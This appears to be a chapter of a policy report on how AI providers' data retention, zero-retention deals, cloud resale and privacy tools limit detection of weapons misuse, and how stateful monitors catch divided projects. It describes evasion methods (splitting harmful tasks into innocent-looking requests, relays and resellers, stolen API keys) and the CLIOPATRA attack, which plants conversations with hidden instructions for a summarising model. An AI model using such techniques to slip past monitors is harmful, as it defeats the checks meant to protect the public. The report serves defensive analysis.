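In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploaded files against a list of known images. No comparable list exists for `drive` commands, so a report about a suspected weapon would depend instead on somebody's interpretation of the traffic.

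## What do privacy rules and contracts keep out of sight?

A provider can examine only the traffic it has. Providers delete most API content within weeks and agree not to store some customers' content at all. Some content never reaches them because a cloud company handles the requests. Banks and hospitals ask for these arrangements for ordinary reasons, and robot and weapons makers can ask for them too.

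### What the companies keep, and for how long

OpenAI logs API use to look for abuse and by default deletes the logs within 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs to protect its services or other people. The logs may include prompts, answers and the results of OpenAI's classifiers. The rules vary by feature. OpenAI may keep logs of a live voice session for 30 days, but it keeps no abuse logs for its transcription service.

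Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard retention period of up to 30 days for API data. But *API and data retention*, Anthropic's developer documentation as it stood in November 2026, says that the company does not keep prompts and answers by default, except for its most capable models. The two pages are hard to reconcile, so a customer would have to check its contract. Both say that Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. Anthropic may keep the classifier's scores for up to seven years.

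Google stored prompts and answers from paying customers for 55 days, according to its 2025 developer documentation. On its free service, it may also use prompts to improve its products and have people read them. Human reviewers could therefore see more of a hobbyist's drone project on the free service than of a defence contractor's on the paid one.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't train their models on API content without permission, but that restriction doesn't determine who can read the content. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter.

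Short retention periods make slow projects harder to investigate. If a weapons team works for four months and triggers no classifier until the last week, the provider may have only about the last month of conversations to examine. It may have already deleted any first-week conversations in which the team explained what it was building.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Under zero data retention, the provider still receives the whole request, because the model has to read it. The arrangement restricts only what the provider stores after the model answers, so automated checks can run before then. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under this arrangement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes similar checks, which evaluate each interaction separately.

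Some records survive:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Not stored after the answer | Not stored after the answer |
| Flagged content | Up to two years | Not open to staff, except suspected child-abuse images |
| Classifier results | Kept | A limited signal about the type of activity |
| Schemas | Up to 24 hours after last use, with some features | Counted as "system data" for structured outputs |

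Checking one interaction at a time can still cover earlier activity, because software commonly resends the whole conversation with each request. The rover's latest request might contain an hour of commands and sensor readings. But if the classifier overlooks a suspicious photograph, neither an investigator nor a later version of the classifier can examine it afterward.

The entry for schemas is odd, given how much tool descriptions can disclose. Anthropic caches a schema when the customer wants a guarantee that the model's tool calls will match it. A rover that used this feature every morning could keep its `drive` schema in the cache for months. Anthropic says the feature requires the cache, and there is no public evidence that investigators search it. OpenAI's "system data" also includes metadata and usage statistics, so some of the timing evidence could remain after the text is deleted.

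A customer with a zero-retention agreement can also send data outside its coverage without noticing. Anthropic's file storage, batch processing, code execution and connector for Model Context Protocol tool servers all keep data, and the API does not block these customers from using them. If a robot maker used the connector, for example, zero retention would not cover the data that passed through it.

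Some models are generally excluded from zero retention. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for what it calls Covered Models, which now include Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models. Some eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic chose the Covered Models for their general capabilities, such as software engineering and cybersecurity, rather than for skill at weapons work. Opus 5 hit the simulated car more often than Mythos 5 did, but it is not a Covered Model, so an approved customer could use it with zero retention.

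OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer if it needs to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity. It can then keep content its classifiers flag and have people read it. But it must give the customer written notice first, which would give a weapons developer time to move elsewhere.

### Buying a model through a cloud company

Many firms buy models from the cloud company that already hosts their other software. Who holds the records depends on small differences between products. Anthropic processes the data for Claude Platform on AWS, but Amazon does so for Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. Anthropic is also the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft has resold OpenAI's models on different terms. As of 2025, it ran the abuse checks itself and did not pass customers'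 prompts to OpenAI.

AWS's *Data retention* gives the clearest account of what reaches a model's maker. A customer can run an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock with nothing stored. A customer using Fable 5 or 5.1 normally has to let AWS keep its prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read them. Anthropic requires this review for access but does not receive the content. In June, AWS required Fable 5 customers to let it share their data with the model's provider, but it no longer supports such sharing.

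A reviewer at Amazon could therefore examine pictures from a suspicious drone while the investigators who handled Anthropic's weapons cases knew nothing about it. Anthropic also could not compare the drone's traffic with traffic from an account the same customer held directly with Anthropic. The Pentagon's classified deployment, where Anthropic could not read its own safeguard's risk scores, was an extreme version of a common business arrangement.

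### How to study conversations without reading them

Providers also want to know what people use their models for, and they have built tools that answer this without showing conversations to staff. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's. It works in stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups them into clusters.
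3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still disclose something private.
6. Analysts see the titles, the descriptions and the totals.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The published results covered only consumer conversations, but Anthropic later used its privacy-preserving tools to study 998,481 tool calls from its API.

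That study had minimums for both calls and customers. Anthropic notes that tasks that only a few customers perform "will not surface in this analysis". If the minimum were ten customers, one weapons project could make 100,000 of the sampled calls and still be absent from the results. Twenty projects would appear only if their calls were similar enough to fall into the same cluster.

Clio groups items with a method called k-means, which assigns every item to the nearest cluster, so a rare call may not form a small cluster of its own. A command to aim a turret might join several thousand commands to turn security cameras, and the model would then write a title about security cameras. Even if a small weapons firm dominated a cluster, the last check might remove it, because Clio's definition of private information covers anything that identifies a small organisation, such as a 15-person business.

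The absence of weapons from such a study is almost no evidence that there were none in the traffic. Searching for a weapon requires singling out one customer, which the small-cluster rule is meant to prevent.

The minimum cluster size does not reliably protect privacy either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that held synthetic medical conversations. Their attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted the diagnosis. The attacker added conversations resembling the patient's, one fewer than the minimum cluster size, so that the cluster would be just large enough to be kept if the patient's conversation joined it. The planted conversations also contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the patient's details. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations,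 and the answers were almost always right. It worked on fewer patients when the collection was larger.

In August 2026 Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The auditors Anthropic hired could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider an outsider who plants conversations and reads the published results. Planting enough conversations in live traffic would be much harder than in a local copy, though the distillation campaigns show that some groups can operate thousands of accounts.

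*Urania* (2025) takes a stricter approach, based on differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely if any one conversation were missing from the data:

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The analyst chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. With ε = 1, a report can multiply the odds that a particular conversation was in the data by at most about 2.7. If those odds started at 1 in 50,000, the report could raise them only to about 1 in 18,000. Practical versions allow a tiny chance of exceeding this limit. Stronger privacy also reduces what a report can reveal about a weapons project that appears in a single conversation.

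### From a blocked request to an investigation

Safety teams can use the same kind of clustering to decide where to look. Tamkin and colleagues report that it led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, which the company banned. Clustering suited this case because the accounts were numerous and alike. A weapons project that uses one account is more likely to be found through a classifier or a tip, after which investigators examine that customer specifically.

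The biology investigation that began with a blocked grant application shows what such an inquiry can find and what zero retention can hide. The application, from May 2026, was for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The virus causes severe pain and fever that can last for months. Such research can help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. But the application listed a military research institute as the site of the work, so the company kept investigating even though it had blocked every exchange.

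Anthropic found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to get around regional blocks and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Its developers also used Claude to build the platform, but they accessed it through grey-market resellers and false accounts, outside the zero-retention service. Much of what Anthropic learned about the platform's design may have come from that development work.

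Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator returned within days. Weeks later, developers were using new consumer subscriptions under different identities, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

Zero retention removed the record that might have shown who the users were and what else they had asked. It did not fully defeat the safeguards. A classifier still stopped the grant request, and the users' return had as much to do with intermediaries as with storage. A drone company could divide its traffic in the same way without planning to hide anything. Its engineers might write the flight software through ordinary accounts while the finished drones sent their images through a zero-retention service. The provider would then have a record of the engineering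 work and almost none of the live control.

### What the law asks of a provider

European data-protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A robot maker that builds on a hosted model is normally the controller, and the model's provider is its processor. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) is a contract between controller and processor for API customers.

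Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a processor to use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. A provider that wanted to search stored audio for motor noise would therefore need either permission in the contract or its own justification, perhaps a legitimate interest in preventing harm.

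A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data. The stricter rules for biometric data in Article 9 of the GDPR apply when software uses the voice to identify the speaker. Checking a recording for propeller noise would not trigger those rules, but matching one engineer's voice across several accounts probably would.

Bystanders also have privacy rights, even though they never agreed to anyone's terms. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, but in *Ryneš* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A delivery robot's camera would be even harder to fit within the exemption. The robot's maker must also collect no more personal data than it needs, which is a good reason to blur faces or process images on the robot. Either measure would protect passers-by but leave the provider with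 less evidence of where the robot was and what it was doing.

None of the main laws clearly obliges a provider to search for weapons:

- US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but says that they need not go looking.
- The EU's Digital Services Act rules out any general duty to monitor. Article 18 requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, though it is unsettled whether a model's API counts as hosting.
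- The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A suspicion about a customer's turret is not yet an incident.
- The US Stored Communications Act, where it applies, lets a company disclose messages to the government in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury. It permits this without requiring it.

OpenAI also makes customers with zero retention responsible for their own users' conduct and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. These responsibilities may then fall on the company that built the machine.

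### Confidentiality and inspection

Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about data retention, and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out their objections. Many of these customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, market-sensitive information or reports on drug safety. Robots add other sensitive data, such as tool results that can disclose what a company makes and how fast, and camera footage of hospital patients.

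Stored content is also available to anyone who can compel the provider to hand it over. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. A dissident whose government can pressure a provider has a similar reason to prefer a company that keeps nothing.

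But inspection can also help dissidents. Anthropic's September report describes a local state-security bureau in China that used Claude to profile activists abroad and asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it would have been unlikely to recognise the operation from billing records alone.

Anthropic's main argument for retention is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of variations of a blocked prompt until one works, or use credentials stolen from an innocent company. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes Anthropic's prediction that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". OpenAI also says it needs context over time to detect risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews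 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The companies disagreed about whether the provider has to hold the content to get that context.

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer or plan systems that let customers keep the records in storage they control. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, automated software examines related interactions together, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic planned to introduce its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud account, and the alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to staff the alert queue.

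Anthropic's design makes sense for a bank worried about a stolen key or a rogue employee. It is much weaker if the customer is building a weapon, because the alert would go to that same customer. Anthropic may regard that risk as small, since its real-time classifiers would still run and the firms it consulted are well known. Its examples of misuse are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, not conventional weapons or robots.

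OpenAI's design gives the provider only a little information. An alert marked "weapons, high severity" would look the same for an attack drone and for the film crew's drone that follows a car. Most such alerts would probably be false, so OpenAI would need more information before closing an account, but its staff could not open the conversation to get it. They could ask the customer to share the records. An innocent film crew would have good reason to agree, but a weapons developer could refuse, or might try to delete the most incriminating parts before sharing the rest, if the storage system allowed it.

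## What happens when a project is divided among sessions, accounts and models?

Even if a drone company gives OpenAI every record of its OpenAI traffic, those records may cover only part of the project. The company may have designed the airframe with Claude, written the tracking software with an open-weight model and used OpenAI's model only for the manual. Each provider then has a set of requests that make sense on their own.

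Engineers often divide work this way for ordinary reasons. They specialise, their coding agents start a new session for each task, and they switch to whichever model is cheapest that month. A weapons team divides its work for the same reasons, and may also do so to hide its purpose, as the group in Yemen did.

### Why each part looks ordinary

A classifier that checks requests one at a time can use only the text of each request. Suppose someone requests, in separate sessions, software that keeps a small aircraft level in wind, software that recognises a lorry in a photograph, and an estimate of how far a battery will carry a two-kilogram load. Students, surveyors and delivery firms make the same requests. If the three answers end up in one weapon, none of the requests shows this, so a stricter classifier would mostly block more legitimate users.

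*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem with 50 difficult biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them when asked directly. When the researchers had another model break the questions into ordinary-looking parts, GPT-5 answered 48% of the parts. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, was barely better than chance at telling these parts from parts of harmless questions, with a ranking score of 0.60 (0.5 is chance). Training it on similar examples raised the score to 0.76.

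Brown and colleagues also cite a physical attack in January 2025, when a man detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets (a product for shooting practice), the speed of certain rounds, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. People often ask about a plan one piece at a time, and the paper gives no evidence that he did so to conceal a larger request.

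### The divided projects that Anthropic found

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-30006, an Iranian malware developer who targeted people inside Iran and used free Claude.ai accounts across 16 organisations with one operator each. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the developer also divided projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic found that its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the work arrived in later, smaller sessions.

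The report gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so outsiders can't tell how large the drop was. The case also involved Anthropic's consumer website, not its API. A paying API customer leaves billing records that could help connect the sessions, but may also send far more traffic, which would make those sessions harder to find.

In another case, GTG-27006, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses. The goods included several thousand solar wafers made for spacecraft, oxygen systems for aircrew, and German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. Anthropic judged that the customers were probably in Russia's government and defence industry. It said such buying was particularly hard to detect because the requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane".

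The manager also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Someone on a divided project often has to explain all of it to a boss or funder. If the provider can see that explanation, it can reveal more than hundreds of supplier searches. Anthropic doesn't say whether it first detected the operation through the briefings.

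Other customers divided their work among models. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps with 4,700 fake personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote the conversations, a small model from another company suggested replies for hired workers, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any single exchange.

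A robot's developer could divide live control in a similar way, using one company's model to interpret the camera images, another's to handle speech and a third's to choose the next movement. The first company would receive the images but none of the commands, and the third might handle the commands without receiving the images.

The developer of the platform behind the blocked chikungunya grant application built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic could investigate the requests that reached Claude, but it needed the competitor's help to find out what happened to the rest. The Chinese electronic-warfare researcher connected software to a self-hosted model, so Anthropic had no other provider to ask.

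### Eight weak clues

As a hypothetical example, suppose the odds that a customer is building a weapon start at 1 to 50,000. The provider finds eight sessions, each four times as likely to come from a weapons project as from an innocent one. If the sessions are independent evidence, each multiplies the odds by four:

odds after n sessions = (1 ÷ 50,000) × 4ⁿ

One session raises the odds that the project is a weapon to 4 to 50,000, which would hardly justify further review. Four sessions raise them to 256 to 50,000, or about 1 to 195. After all eight, the odds are 65,536 to 50,000, or about 1.3 to 1, so a weapon is slightly more likely than not. A provider that judged each session separately would never find odds above 4 to 50,000.

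Real sessions aren't independent. Someone who asks how to keep a drone level will probably ask about its motors and battery too, whatever the drone is for. Once the provider knows about the first session, the others are much less surprising. If the first multiplied the odds by four and each of the other seven by only 1.2, the combined odds would be about 14 to 50,000, or 1 to 3,500.

An innocent drone maker could also score as high as a weapons team. The factor of four compares weapons projects with all innocent projects, most of which have nothing to do with aircraft. Suppose 20 weapons projects and 500 innocent drone makers use the provider, and both are equally likely to produce all eight sessions. The odds that a project with all eight is a weapons project are then 1 to 25, even if nobody else produces them. Joining the sessions helps the provider find drone projects, but to identify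 the weapons projects among them, it needs something an innocent drone maker would be less likely to send, such as a conversation about a warhead.

The provider also has to count the innocent sessions, because a customer with 400 sessions may produce eight suspicious ones by chance. But innocent sessions don't clear an account, since an engineer who works on a weapon may also have a day job, as the Russian drone-swarm team did.

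### Monitors that read more than one request

A stateful monitor uses earlier requests to judge the next one. The simplest kind reads a whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests this with about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, including 582 in which a user spreads a harmful goal over three to thirteen requests. When allowed to flag up to 10% of innocent conversations, a monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% of the divided tasks, while one that read only the agent's current message caught 78%. The 78% is higher than the biology results might suggest, perhaps because this monitor judged what the agent was doing instead of what the user had asked.

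A 10% false-positive rate would mean 100,000 false alerts among a million innocent projects. The benchmark also tests whether the first alert comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The monitor that read everything did so in at most 17% of the divided tasks, and the best monitor in about 50%. Most badly timed alerts came too early. An early alert could stop a robot that had done nothing wrong, and a late one could arrive after the robot had moved. One AI model wrote the agents' side of these transcripts and simulated their tools, so real conversations could produce different results.

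A second kind of monitor tracks a user across conversations. Brown and colleagues tested one in 2025 that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and passes them to a language model. The ranking score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard. The monitor takes fairly little compute, since it needs one extra model call. But false positives rose considerably when most of a harmful user's requests were innocent, which could easily be true of an engineer who also uses the model for an ordinary job. The monitor also works only if requests from the same user can be linked.

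Davis Brown, who co-led that study, was also the lead author of one that looks for related work across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, gave each request a suspicion score and grouped it with similar requests from other accounts. A language model then examined the groups that looked most suspicious. The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions:

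| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The comparison across accounts added almost no delay for about 99% of the traffic. It also caught some people trying to get round the safeguards in other ways, because they reused similar attempts under different accounts. But Brown and colleagues found that the comparison's advantage narrowed as innocent traffic grew, and even 100 innocent cases to 1 harmful one is far below the 50,000 to 1 expected with 20 weapons among a million projects. If the rates in the last row held at that ratio, the monitor would find about 13 of the weapons and stop about 14,700 innocent projects.

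*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses no account information. It learns to recognise requests that serve the same harmful goal even when their wording has little in common. The team trained and tested it on different parts of a collection of 3.62 million requests. It stopped at least one request for more than 76% of the harmful goals and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. It can run on four data-centre graphics processors. In one test, it first stepped in at the second or third request on average, so an attacker would already have received one or two answers.

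*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, had much less encouraging results. Its test has 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of software that attackers ask for. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best practical monitor within both limits still let about 98% of the attacks succeed. An adapted version of TwinGate blocked almost nothing at settings that met both limits. At settings that met only the 1% limit, it blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

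Most of the monitors were good at identifying what a request was for, but they failed because they had no way to determine which users' answers would be combined. For comparison, Sun and colleagues included a hypothetical monitor that was given this information, and it stopped every attack without blocking any innocent requests. They also proved that a useful defence is possible, at least against an attacker who can't keep retrying, if innocent users return under identities the provider recognises. If innocent users look as new and unconnected as attackers do, stronger protection always means blocking more innocent users.

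A weapons monitor would face the same difficulty with drone makers, whose requests overlap with those of a weapons team. None of these five studies tested robots or conventional weapons, so their detection rates can't be applied directly to either. But the last study gives a provider good reason to invest in knowing who its customers are, as well as in analyzing their requests better.

### What could join the pieces

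Providers already have several ways to connect requests, each with a cost in privacy:

| Method | Current use | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Account linking | Anthropic uses it in investigations | The provider compares the addresses, payments and habits of many innocent people |
| Identity checks | Anthropic can require one after signs of abuse | Customers hand over proof of who they are |
| End-user identifiers | OpenAI lets API customers send them | One person's requests form a lasting record, even without a name |
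| Declared uses | Some sign-up questions and vetted-access schemes | A firm may have to disclose an unannounced product |
| Sharing between companies | Anthropic shares findings from investigations | Suspicion can follow a customer from one company to the next |

Account linking has the best public record. Anthropic used it to connect the Russian team's nine accounts, and the company tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one by one. But one account can contain several people's work. An account that Anthropic investigated over a virus-research grant turned out to belong to a reseller who relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treated the account's tens of thousands of messages as one project would have mixed those customers' work together.

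Stolen API keys, which let software use somebody else's account, cause the same mistake. Anthropic describes a political hacker who used only stolen keys for a month, which mixed the hacker's traffic with that of the keys' owners. If a weapons developer used a crop-sprayer company's key, the company's account would contain requests for both the sprayer and the weapon. Closing the account would stop the developer's requests but also cut off the company's machines.

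Linking accounts to an institution doesn't show what they are used for either. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

Identity checks make it harder to keep opening accounts and help a provider recognise returning customers. Since 2003, US banks have had to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. Anthropic can require verification when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Because the check follows a sign of abuse, it does little to link accounts that have raised no suspicion. Checking everyone would link more of them, but a dissident might then have to choose between giving a foreign company an identity document and going without the model.

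A verified account may also be used by someone other than the person who was verified. A thief with a stolen API key benefits from the owner's good record, and Anthropic reports that criminals hijacked sessions at other services after the victims had passed genuine identity checks. Even when the user is the verified person, the provider cannot tell from a drone engineer's name what the drone is for.

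End-user identifiers, such as OpenAI's safety identifiers, distinguish a robot maker's individual customers. An identifier can be a code that doesn't reveal the person's name to OpenAI. But two robot makers may give the same person different codes, and then OpenAI can't match them. Because the maker assigns the codes itself, they could help expose a dangerous user of an honest company's robots, but not a company that is itself building a weapon.

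A provider can compare a customer's traffic with the use the customer declared. A company that says it makes crop sprayers should eventually send field maps and tank levels. If it sends a strike plan instead, the false declaration is further evidence of misuse. But PIRG's testers found that most providers ask little about intended use at sign-up.

Anthropic has concluded that the safe way to offer its most capable models' biology skills is through programmes for trusted users, because a classifier can't reliably detect the intent behind advanced research. The argument also applies to drone software, since a film crew and an attacker can use the same code. But far more people write drone software than engineer viruses, so vetting them would be much more work, and many hobbyists have no institution to vouch for them.

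Companies can connect work done on each other's models only by sharing information, which they already do in some cases. Anthropic gave other laboratories its findings about the dating apps and about weapons developers who had also worked on other platforms, and OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan campaign. These exchanges followed investigations. If a project looks ordinary to every company that handles part of it, none of them has a reason to contact the others.

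*Living Off the LLM* (2025) proposes a standard format for describing patterns of misuse, so that many contributors could write and share detection rules. The proposal is modelled on Snort, a program that uses shared rules to recognise attacks on computer networks. AI companies could exchange such rules without exchanging customers' data. But a rule meant to catch a divided weapons project by matching work on flight control followed by work on vehicle recognition would also flag ordinary drone makers, and it would do so at every company that adopted it.

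Sharing customers' names would make it easier for providers to connect the parts of a divided project, but it would also spread mistakes. A drone maker wrongly suspected by one provider could lose access to several providers' models and might never learn which provider first raised the suspicion. Providers could limit the damage by also sharing their evidence, so that each could judge for itself, but that would disclose more about the customer.

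All five methods depend on a company that receives the requests, so none works on an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. The model's developer can't demand identification from a person who already has the file. A firm that rents out servers may know who is paying, but it doesn't necessarily monitor what the model is doing. If a team did the incriminating part of its work on its own copy, the hosted providers could pool all their records and still see only what looked like an ordinary drone project.
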